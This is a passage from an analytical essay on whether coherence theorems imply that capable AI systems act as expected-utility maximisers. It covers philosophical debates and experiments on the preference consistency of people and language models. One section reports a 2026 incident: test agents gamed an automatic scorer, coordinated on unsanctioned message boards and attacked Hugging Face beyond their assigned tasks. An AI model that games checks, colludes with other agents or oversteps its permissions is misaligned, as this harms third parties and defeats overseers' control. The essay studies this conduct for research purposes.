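Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles, because a machine with a price for every move already has complete preferences. The two of them agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error. Writers can safely leave out a condition that nobody doubts, but completeness is the axiom that a capable system could most plausibly violate.

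Oliver Habryka thought the title of Thornley's "There are no coherence theorems" was wrong, since the theorems exist and bear on coherence. Critics also doubted that anyone held the view under attack. They argued that a powerful system might violate the axioms in one trivial case that never comes up, and that nobody who worries about advanced AI would care. Thornley answered that he was denying the weaker claim that every agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. An agent with many gaps in its preferences can avoid such strategies in every situation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

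Another objection was that decision theory describes what agents do, not how they represent their preferences internally. An agent that remembers its past choices and sticks to them may look from outside as if it had complete preferences. Thornley replied that we can't predict anything from outward behaviour until we say what the preferences are about. If a machine pays to swap goods in a circle, we must assume that it cares about the goods, and not the sequence of swaps, to predict from the coherence argument that it will change its behaviour. He argued that once we specify what the preferences are about, we can also observe gaps in them from outside.

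Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of a system that is good at steering the future, doesn't fit expected-utility maximisation, and wastes nothing. He complained that even a rock could be exempted from the theorem by denying that it has preferences. He also pointed out that agents can waste resources by passing up free gains as well as by giving something up for nothing. Thornley answered that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. He added that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be as powerful as we like.

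An agent with incomplete preferences can miss free gains. For example, a trader might have ten apples and ten bananas, no exchange rate between them, and a rule of accepting only trades that leave it with at least as much of each. It would refuse to trade one apple for 1,000 bananas, and then refuse to trade one banana for 1,000 apples. Accepting both trades would have left it with 1,009 of each. If it had known about both offers, it could have planned to accept both. If offers arrive unannounced, Thornley's policy allows the trader to accept the first one but doesn't require it to. A trader with almost any exchange rate would do better.

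Thornley came to doubt that advanced AI systems would know all their offers in advance, and conceded that this might restore the case for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to carrots, but has a preferential gap between apples and carrots. Offered an apple or a carrot, it might take the carrot. It would then pay a penny to swap the carrot for a banana and another penny to swap the banana for an apple, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that knew about these swaps in advance would see that taking the carrot leads to an apple minus two pence, and would take the apple instead.

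An agent with complete preferences can also lose out if it lacks foresight, for example by declining a good option because it wrongly expects a better one. That loss comes from a false belief, whereas the agent with the carrot could lose out without having any false beliefs.

Wentworth and Lorell, who had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences tend to fill them, later published a toy coherence theorem, one of the essays in LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*. It concerns an agent that cares only about the final state. For example, a robot might be able to move freely between three rooms for an hour but always stay where it starts. When it starts in the kitchen, it could finish in the hall but doesn't. If staying put is the best policy, the kitchen must be at least as good a place to finish as the hall. The same reasoning applies in the other direction and to every other pair of rooms,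 so the rooms must all be equally good, and any other policy would be just as good as staying put.

This theorem shows that expected-utility maximisation can exclude some behaviour once we limit what the utilities depend on. A preference about where the robot finishes can't explain why it stays still. But the theorem assumes completeness, because it assigns a value to every final state. It also doesn't establish whether real systems care only about final states, and the robot may be staying still to save its battery.

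### Whether training would remove every inconsistency

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the coherence argument in 2023, in work that Harris summarises for the Global Priorities Institute. Bales was interested in artificial general intelligence, by which he meant systems that can do creative, scientific, economic, political and military thinking roughly as well as people. He divided the case for modelling such systems as expected-utility maximisers into three claims:

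- Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is open to a series of trades that ends in a sure loss.
- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence won't be open to such trades.
- Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as an expected-utility maximiser helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejected all three, though he thought weaker versions might survive.

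The argument from exploitability fails for the continuity axiom, because the closest thing to a money pump against an agent that violates it leads only to fixed payments to avoid tiny risks, not to a sure loss. Bales saw no reason why a capable system must avoid such payments. For example, a system that counts suffering as worse the more people suffer might regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and be willing to pay something to avoid any chance of it. The system needn't be easy to exploit. If a stranger promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider that the stranger was probably lying and that the £100 might do more for the same goal elsewhere.

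Modellers could drop continuity and use a more general theory, which would rule out less behaviour, or they could keep continuity as a simplification. Bales took the second option seriously, since a model can be useful even if one of its assumptions is made only for convenience.

Bales suspected that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model a system's behaviour, while Thornley thinks it fails against an agent that remembers what it has turned down. Bales attributed the disagreement to their different aims, because he took Thornley to be asking whether AI systems will actually decide by maximising expected utility. This difference doesn't seem enough to save the argument, because an agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids the loss in its behaviour, however it makes its decisions.

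Avoidance is the claim that matters most for prediction, and Bales questioned it by looking at institutions that survive strong competition. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can give them cyclic preferences (the Condorcet paradox). These companies survive anyway, so either the cycles do little damage or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Democracies can also cycle between policies as governments change.

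These examples are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear. A board can't get rid of cycles in its preferences without changing how it shares power among its directors, but developers who find a cycle in a single AI system may be able to train it away.

Bales's better argument is that a system gains nothing from immunity to exploitation that never happens. To exploit a cycle in a system's preferences, someone has to know those preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to make the right offers. If the cycle involves a rare mineral, they need a supply of it. Someone who wants the system's money could instead use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, and immunity to money pumps doesn't protect against any of these.

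A system with inconsistent preferences can incur losses without anyone exploiting it if ordinary events lead it in circles, as happens to Omohundro's commuter, who keeps taking taxis between three cities. Training should remove such losses when they are common, but it is much less likely to remove an inconsistency that appears only in a sequence of choices the system never faces.

Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that developers could use elsewhere. They might save a system more money by making it better at finance than by removing rare preference cycles. Exact consistency would also take an enormous amount of computation. If a system distinguishes situations by 300 yes-or-no features, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, a number with 91 digits. Some researchers argue that even acting as if one maximised expected utility over so many situations is infeasible, since any system that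 did so would have had to solve the same problem somehow. A system can make the problem easier by using fewer features, but it will then overlook some differences between situations.

Yudkowsky accepted on Arbital that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argued that people might still be unable to notice the failures of a system much more intelligent than themselves. Similarly, a chess program can't search every line of play, so it makes mistakes, but the best human players can rarely find them. For people dealing with a much more intelligent system, a model that ignores its mistakes may work well. The model would work less well for predicting how the system would fare against an equally capable one.

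The last disadvantage Bales describes arises when an AI system designs its successor. Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give the successor an ordering, it has to leave out at least one of these preferences. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, the successor will spend resources to get A instead of C, which the designer considers a worse outcome.

This is a drawback if the designer cares about the outcomes themselves and not just about which agent brings them about. The designer might still remove the cycle, and accept a few bad choices between A and C, if those choices are rare and the cycle regularly wastes resources. But we can't assume that every system will want to repair itself in this way, contrary to what Omohundro's early work on self-improvement suggested.

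### What expected utility would leave open

Even if capable systems did act as expected-utility maximisers, this alone wouldn't let us predict their behaviour, because some utility function fits anything a system does. Bales pointed out that beliefs create the same problem. If we know that a chess program values only winning but may attribute any beliefs to it, we can explain why it gives away its queen by saying it expects this to win. To predict a system's behaviour, we therefore need to restrict both the utilities and the probabilities we attribute to it.

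Bales suggested looking for such restrictions in current training methods, or in general reasons why successful systems might have simple goals. A system whose utility function gives one point for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, would have reason to keep itself running and to acquire computers, because both would help it win more games. A system whose goal was to win one game this afternoon would have much less reason to do either.

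Both systems are expected-utility maximisers, so the difference between them comes from their goals. Harris asks whether assumptions about goals would therefore drive the predictions and make the utility framework redundant. The framework would not be entirely redundant, because we can still use it to work out how a system with a given goal should weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. But the dangerous behaviour that many people expect from advanced AI follows mainly from the content of the system's goals and how widely they extend.

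The weaker claims are easier to defend. In 2021 Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, argued that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. She allowed that the situations in which an incoherent agent loses out may never arise. On this view, inconsistency is a disadvantage that a system or its developers have some reason to reduce. How far they reduce it depends on what else they could improve and how much the inconsistency harms performance.

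Bales similarly thought that pressure against exploitation might bring systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in common situations and in those where someone is likely to exploit them. For example, if Robert has to choose every month between spending his budget on dialysis machines and on nurse training, competition for funds will push him towards a consistent exchange rate between them. But he may have no view about how many dialysis machines a new opera house is worth, and this may never harm his hospital. An AI system could likewise be very consistent on the kinds of task it trained on and much less so elsewhere.

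Shah thinks coherence theorems can't show that AI is dangerous without a separate argument that AI systems will pursue goals. He thinks there are plausible arguments for this that don't depend on coherence. For example, people want systems that complete long projects, so they have reason to build systems that make plans and overcome obstacles. Richard Ngo, in his 2019 essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, was more sceptical of the notion of coherence itself.

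A system can pursue a goal without a utility function that covers every possible outcome. Suppose a coding agent keeps working until its program passes every test. It tries another method when one fails, looks for missing information and restores files that someone has deleted. We can predict a lot about its behaviour from this goal without assuming that it has a preference between two paintings, or between every pair of lotteries over the future of the world.

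### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how persistently current AI systems can pursue a goal. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on tasks that required them to break into software, and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them made contact through a message board. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

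Some of the tasks were impossible because of a flaw in the test. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the required answers, but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They divided up the work of defeating this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. Many joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

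Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the records, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account. Their figures are approximate, but they based the main sequence of events on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 detailed records of individual agents.

Expected-utility theory with no limits on the utility function couldn't have predicted the attack, because it would have fitted equally well if every agent had reported that its task was impossible and stopped. Suppose instead that each agent's utility is 1 if the scorer passes it and 0 otherwise. An agent with an impossible task then does better by trying any method that might fool the scorer than by giving up, and information about the scorer becomes valuable. This model predicts the cheating, and it makes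 an attack on another company unsurprising if the agent sees a way to learn something useful and no penalty for trying. But it does so by assuming that the agents care only about passing, and we would have needed to know about their training to assume that.

The same model is harder to apply to agents that risked failing their own tasks to find things out for the group. Some of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose. Others may have expected help in return, or may have been pursuing the group's success. A different utility function fits each explanation, and we can't tell from the attack alone which explanation is right.

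Nothing in the incident required a complete preference ordering either. An agent that preferred passing to failing, and could plan, persist and cooperate, might have behaved the same way without ranking outcomes unrelated to its task. Goal-directedness in Shah's sense is therefore enough to explain the main pattern, though it is too vague to have predicted the scale of the cooperation.

The agents also wasted days working to defeat a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented, so submitting the answers would have worked. The agents were acting sensibly on a false belief, so this isn't a dominated strategy of the kind in the coherence argument. But it shows that a system can be very good at pursuing a goal and still waste a great deal of effort through mistakes that no ordering of its preferences would prevent.

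Evidence of the agents' earlier behaviour would have helped prediction more than any of the axioms. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* (2026), OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Someone who knew this could have expected them to look for similar channels during the test. Even so, one of the investigators titled her own account, published in Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

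One agent discovered what the others were doing, judged it malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong version. Anyone who assumed that every agent's only goal was to pass the test would have mispredicted this one's behaviour.

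## What experiments on people and language models show

If greater capability makes preferences more coherent, more capable agents should make more consistent choices. Psychologists and economists have tested people's consistency for decades, and researchers now run similar tests on language models. But both people and models tend to answer the same question differently when asked again, so even a clear cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, is hard to interpret.

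### Choices that vary

Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over juice on Tuesday and juice over tea on Wednesday. Her choices form a cycle, but she may have been in a different mood on Wednesday, or have picked at random between two drinks she likes equally. To test whether her preferences are cyclic, an experimenter has to offer her each pair many times, record how often she chooses each drink, and decide which frequencies someone with transitive preferences could produce.

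Under weak stochastic transitivity, a person counts as preferring A to B if p(A, B), the probability that she chooses A over B, is at least ½, and these preferences must be transitive. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that if p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least ½, then p(A, C) is at least as high as the larger of the two. The reasoning is that if she ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice, then tea is further above juice than above coffee, so a passing mood should reverse her choice between tea and juice less often.

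Both standards assume one ranking with some noise around it. She might instead have several rankings. Suppose that each day she goes by taste, price or health, picked at random, and that these rank the drinks as in the Condorcet example. She will then take tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each two-thirds of the time. This violates both standards, although every ranking she uses is transitive.

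But switching between rankings can't explain every pattern. If she ranks tea above coffee on 60% of days and coffee above juice on 80%, both rankings must hold on at least 40% of days, and on those days she also ranks tea above juice. The table gives the lowest frequency of choosing tea over juice that each standard allows.

| Tea over coffee | Coffee over juice | Weak | Strong | Switching between rankings |
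|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In random-utility models, the utilities themselves fluctuate. Some authors use the term broadly, to include models of a person who switches between unrelated rankings. Others use it only for models that start with a single set of scores and add independent noise of the same size to each. These narrower models imply strong stochastic transitivity.

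### Four studies of people

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), using five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed participants each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected people to choose between neighbours by the size of the prize, preferring a to b, b to c and so on, but to choose e over a because they would notice the difference in chances. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who showed some tendency to do this, and offered each of them every pair 20 times. Most of the eight produced the predicted cycle. Because he had selected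 them for this tendency, the experiment is evidence that such cycles can occur, but not that they are common.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies. They objected that researchers had treated violations of weak stochastic transitivity as violations of transitivity itself, although someone whose rankings are always transitive can violate weak stochastic transitivity by switching between them. They found that the data from many of the studies were consistent with such switching. This undermines much of the evidence for cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are transitive, because the switching model fits many different patterns of choice. It also gives little support to predicting people's choices from a single utility function.

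Economists often test whether people's choices are consistent by giving them budgets to spend. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each. In each problem, participants divided a budget between two accounts, whose prices varied from problem to problem. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to. Choices conflict if, for example, someone buys one combination when a second would have cost less, then buys the second when the first would have cost less.

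Choi and colleagues scored each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove all such conflicts. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and the average was about 0.88. People with more education and income tended to score higher, and a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth. This fits the idea that inconsistency loses people money, though the same habits of mind might produce both consistency and wealth. A person can also score 1 while choosing badly, for example by putting everything into the left-hand account whatever the prices, even when the right-hand account offers a larger prize at the same odds.

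We can't learn much about completeness from these three studies, because participants had to choose something. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people report that they couldn't rank two gambles, and used the rankings people did give to estimate their preferences and decide their payments. About 40% of participants reported at least one pair they couldn't rank, though most did so rarely. When Nielsen and Rigotti forced people to choose, they saw more inconsistencies and reversals. Some apparent failures of transitivity may therefore be failures of completeness, hidden because the experimenter insisted on an answer.

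### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Most experiments on language models require the model to choose one of the options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of them to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would be recorded as choosing each outcome 50% of the time.

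They then fitted a utility model from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into 50% and large differences into nearly 0% or 100%. For instance, if x averages 1 and y averages 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

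A utility function fit the preferences of larger models better, and those preferences contained fewer cycles. When Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes at random, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Answering by coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. But random sets of three are a fairly easy test, because the outcomes are often far apart in value, and even a rough ranking gets those right.

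Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more complete preferences. They measured decisiveness, meaning how strongly a model favours one option over the other when they vary the wording and order of the question, but this is not the same as completeness. An agent that is indifferent between every pair of options has complete preferences but would score as highly indecisive. An agent with a preferential gap between two options might still choose the same one every time, perhaps out of habit, and would score as decisive even though its preferences are incomplete.

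A forced choice between "A" and "B" can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, because an agent in either state could give either answer. Telling them apart would take a small-improvement test. Mazeika and colleagues accept that preferential gaps are possible in principle, and that decisive answers could still be randomly arranged. Their results on cycles are therefore much better evidence for transitivity than their results on decisiveness are for completeness.

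### A hundred ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether these preferences hold when the outcomes are changed. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had another language model write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one feature at a time. A statement about a recession, for example, could become a "ladder" of seven recessions from the deepest to the mildest. After an audit they kept 100 ladders.

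Ajayi and colleagues then compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven rungs over one of the unrelated statements. If a model prefers each rung to the one below, its curves should never fall. They call a curve that never falls strictly monotone, even if it stays level in places.

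GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% of its curves when it answered immediately, and on 58.6% when it could reason in writing first. The models tested in both modes scored as follows:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
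| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test is strict, since one small dip in the win rates is enough to fail it. Seven different win rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries. The models' choices still responded to the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons, and a rung's position helped to predict the other 20% for about 95% of the ladders across all 16 configurations they tested.

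GPT-5.4's failures are not necessarily cycles. When it compared two rungs directly, it chose the higher one at least 99% of the time in both modes. If it also chose rung 4 over some rival statement, and that rival over rung 5, its preferences would form a cycle. But this requires the win rate against the rival to fall from above 50% at rung 4 to below 50% at rung 5. If the rate falls from 90% to 80%, rung 5 still beats the rival, so the curve fails without a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues define several measures that would help here, including a count of dips too large to be due to chance, but they don't report the results, so we can't tell from their headline figures how many of the failures are cycles.

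Gaps in preferences could produce the same failures. Suppose GPT-5.4 prefers a mild recession to a severe one but cannot rank either against a new law on religious freedom. It might choose the severe recession over the law on one occasion and the law over the mild recession on another. Neither choice goes against its preferences, but the curve falls. Scores were lowest on religion and personal freedom, where values often conflict, as we would expect if gaps were responsible. Ajayi and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the failures are not just noise. The pattern is weak evidence for either conclusion, because the final set contained only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

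The ladders could come close to a small-improvement test. Suppose a model reliably chose rung 6 over rung 3, but its choices between a rival option and each of rungs 3 to 6 depended only on which option came first. That would look like a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because a model that was indifferent between the rival and one rung should choose the next rung up over the rival.

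Noise is also a plausible explanation, even though most win rates were close to 0% or 100%. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer almost every time. A model that leans only slightly towards one option will then choose it in nearly all ten repetitions, and a trivial change in wording could reverse all ten. Near-ties would therefore look like firm but contradictory preferences.

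The ladders are also imperfect. Ajayi and colleagues admit that the models may see some neighbouring rungs as effectively equivalent. In one part of the audit, another model judged whether each step changed only the intended feature. Of the 146 ladders it examined, 9 passed clearly, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Ajayi and colleagues allowed the inconclusive ones into the final selection. GPT-5.4's failures probably include some cycles, some gaps and much noise around near-ties, but the published scores don't give the proportions.

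A high score can also be misleading, because a model that rejects all seven rungs every time has a flat curve at 0% and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, but its average curve was notably flat, so part of its success may come from ignoring changes that affected other models' choices.

### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) proposed that a language model may be inconsistent because it switches between several rankings. The usual explanation is that it has one ranking and applies it noisily. The researchers asked seven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) to compare 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

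Chawla and colleagues first tested the usual explanation by measuring how far each model's choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared these shortfalls with those in choices simulated from a single ranking, where larger gaps between items made choices more reliable, without assuming a specific formula for that relationship. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones, even when the wording and order of the questions were fixed. Some of the differences were tiny, however, averaging only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations.

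Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, could explain the choices. This goes too far, because their test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. Thurstone's model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, doesn't assume this. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Thurstone's formula then gives A a 92% chance of beating B but only a 74% chance of beating C. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, although there is a single underlying ranking.

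Some of the choices would be harder for Thurstone's model to explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No set of average utilities can fit all three choices, whatever the spread of each utility.

To look for several rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model. For each comparison, it picks one of up to five rankings, with a fixed probability for each. It then either tosses a coin, with probability α, or chooses by the items' scores θ in that ranking. Under any one ranking, the probability of choosing item i over item j is therefore

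α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A model with several rankings can always fit past choices at least as well as a model with one, so Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and tested how well each model predicted the choices on those pairs. In most cases the mixture of rankings did as well as or better than a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

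Several rankings describe many, but not all, of these models better than one ranking does. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking, although the models' choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity. Gemma 4 31B, for example, had only one ranking in the car dilemmas, so its violations must come from something other than switching between rankings, such as unequal noise.

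Several rankings can come from confusion about a fact rather than from several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its population rankings and 41st in its main one.

The car dilemmas also include human choices, from an online survey called the Moral Machine. Fitting the mixture model to these choices gave three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to favour protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, tended to favour law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives, and the third had 15%. The survey pools many people's answers, so these rankings may belong to different people, whereas each language model's rankings come from a single system.

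### Ranking moral principles

Pooling can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which was morally worse. The seven principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and respect for the sacred. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles in six sets of stories, from the most severe to the least, and in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in total.

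Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a probability for every word that could come next. Wasson and colleagues read off the probabilities of "1" and "2", so they didn't need to ask each question repeatedly. In 36 of the 60 sets, these probabilities satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability on every pair, and only 13 could have come from switching between rankings.

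Wasson and colleagues consider this a poor result, because a model that can't rank wrongs can't be choosing the worse one. But if the models had favoured one story in each pair at random, only about one set in 416 would have passed the weak test. The test also counts near-ties as judgements. If a model gives one story a probability of 50.1%, the test treats it as judging that story worse, so a tiny change could create or remove a violation. The models' choices had a good deal of structure, though most of it was weak.

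The models' sensitivity to order is more damaging. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two stories in every pair changed the model's ranking or its pattern of violations. With one set of stories, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven, but ranked it second from last when Wasson and colleagues reversed the order. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, but it gave the same result in both orders for only three of its six sets of stories.

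When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models now had transitive rankings that were also consistent with switching. The four rankings were nearly identical, and all put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study by Regenwetter and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the switching test on its averages, although none of its 12 separate sets had passed.

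Averaging can make a cycle disappear. Suppose that in one set a model judges x worse than y with probability 0.9, y worse than z with probability 0.9, and x worse than z with probability 0.4, which is a cycle. In another set all three probabilities are 0.9. The averages are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.65, which contain no cycle. Averaging is sensible for estimating a general tendency because it removes the effects of order and wording. But users ask the model one question at a time, and the averaged ranking may not match its answers to any particular version of the question. Mazeika and colleagues' low rate of cycles also comes from pooled answers, so it applies to the models' general tendencies and not to each answer.

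### Whether consistency rises with capability

The evidence that more capable models are more consistent comes mainly from *Utility Engineering*, where cycles became rarer as scores on a general knowledge test rose. The ladders don't show the same trend. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more consistent, but they didn't test this.

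These findings are compatible because a model can become good at telling excellent outcomes from terrible ones, which is enough to avoid most cycles among random outcomes, without becoming reliable on close comparisons. Flat curves also make the ladder scores an uncertain guide to which model is more consistent. In the other two studies, the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of capability. Gemma 4 31B used one ranking in the car dilemmas, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B used about two. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B used about three rankings and Gemma 3 12B used one.

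Written reasoning has a somewhat clearer effect than size. It raised the ladder scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but made little difference to Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and GLM's score fell by almost nine points.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a more uniform benefit from reasoning. Across several model families, models complied with the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by their average payouts. Some of the tasks stated a clear goal, though, so part of the improvement may come from solving a well-defined problem, which needn't reflect any preferences of the model's own.

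When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Yet emotional prompts only slightly lowered compliance with the axioms across their tests. A model can therefore stay fairly consistent within each setting while a few words in the prompt change its apparent preferences. For predicting its choices, these changes matter at least as much as an occasional cycle in its preferences.

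The experiments support a modest version of the claim that more capable agents have more coherent preferences. Larger models make fewer gross errors when ranking options, and reasoning often helps. There is no good evidence yet that capability by itself makes fine-grained preferences consistent, and there is hardly any evidence on whether preferences are complete, because almost every test forces a choice.

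### From stated choices to action

A consistent ranking would matter most if it guided what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting policies. They fitted a utility function for each model in each area, and these functions predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

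Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. They paired prompts that differed only in whether this outcome was high or low in that model's ranking. A panel of three language models judged which piece of writing was better, without seeing the promised outcome.

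| Comparison | How often the first version won | Clear improvement (out of 28 model–task pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The promised outcomes made no detectable difference. A direct request for effort did improve the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than a competition with no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman also found no effect when they let the models reason before writing essays.

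Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences of this kind don't act as incentives. That is well supported for these tasks, but the rankings may still influence behaviour. A conscientious translator might care a great deal which charity receives a donation and still translate equally well for all of them. The models also may not have treated the sponsor as real. The outcome did matter when the sponsor would fund something harmful, as the models' entries then won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor. Training to avoid helping with harm could explain this without the fitted utilities, since Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes themselves.

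Effort is also only one way a preference might show in behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' stated preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This difference is plausible because advising someone where to donate is a choice between outcomes, much like the questions used to fit the utility function, whereas writing a better essay to earn a donation requires the model to treat the outcome as a goal and work towards it.

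A utility function fitted to a model's stated choices is therefore good evidence of how the model will answer similar questions, weaker evidence of the advice it will give, and poor evidence of which outcomes it will work towards. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models available, because of the cost. They accept that goal-like preferences could appear in later models or other settings.

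## What the dispute means for the goals and design of AI agents

If ends can be irrational, a sufficiently intelligent AI agent might see that its goal is bad and drop it. If a rational agent can leave some outcomes unranked, designers might be able to build one that has no preference about being switched off. Both hopes have defenders and face serious objections.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

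Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom's examples include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. By "intelligence" he roughly meant the ability to find good means to an end. The thesis therefore applies the instrumental view of rationality to machines. If intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, having more of it doesn't make an agent more likely to have one final goal than another.

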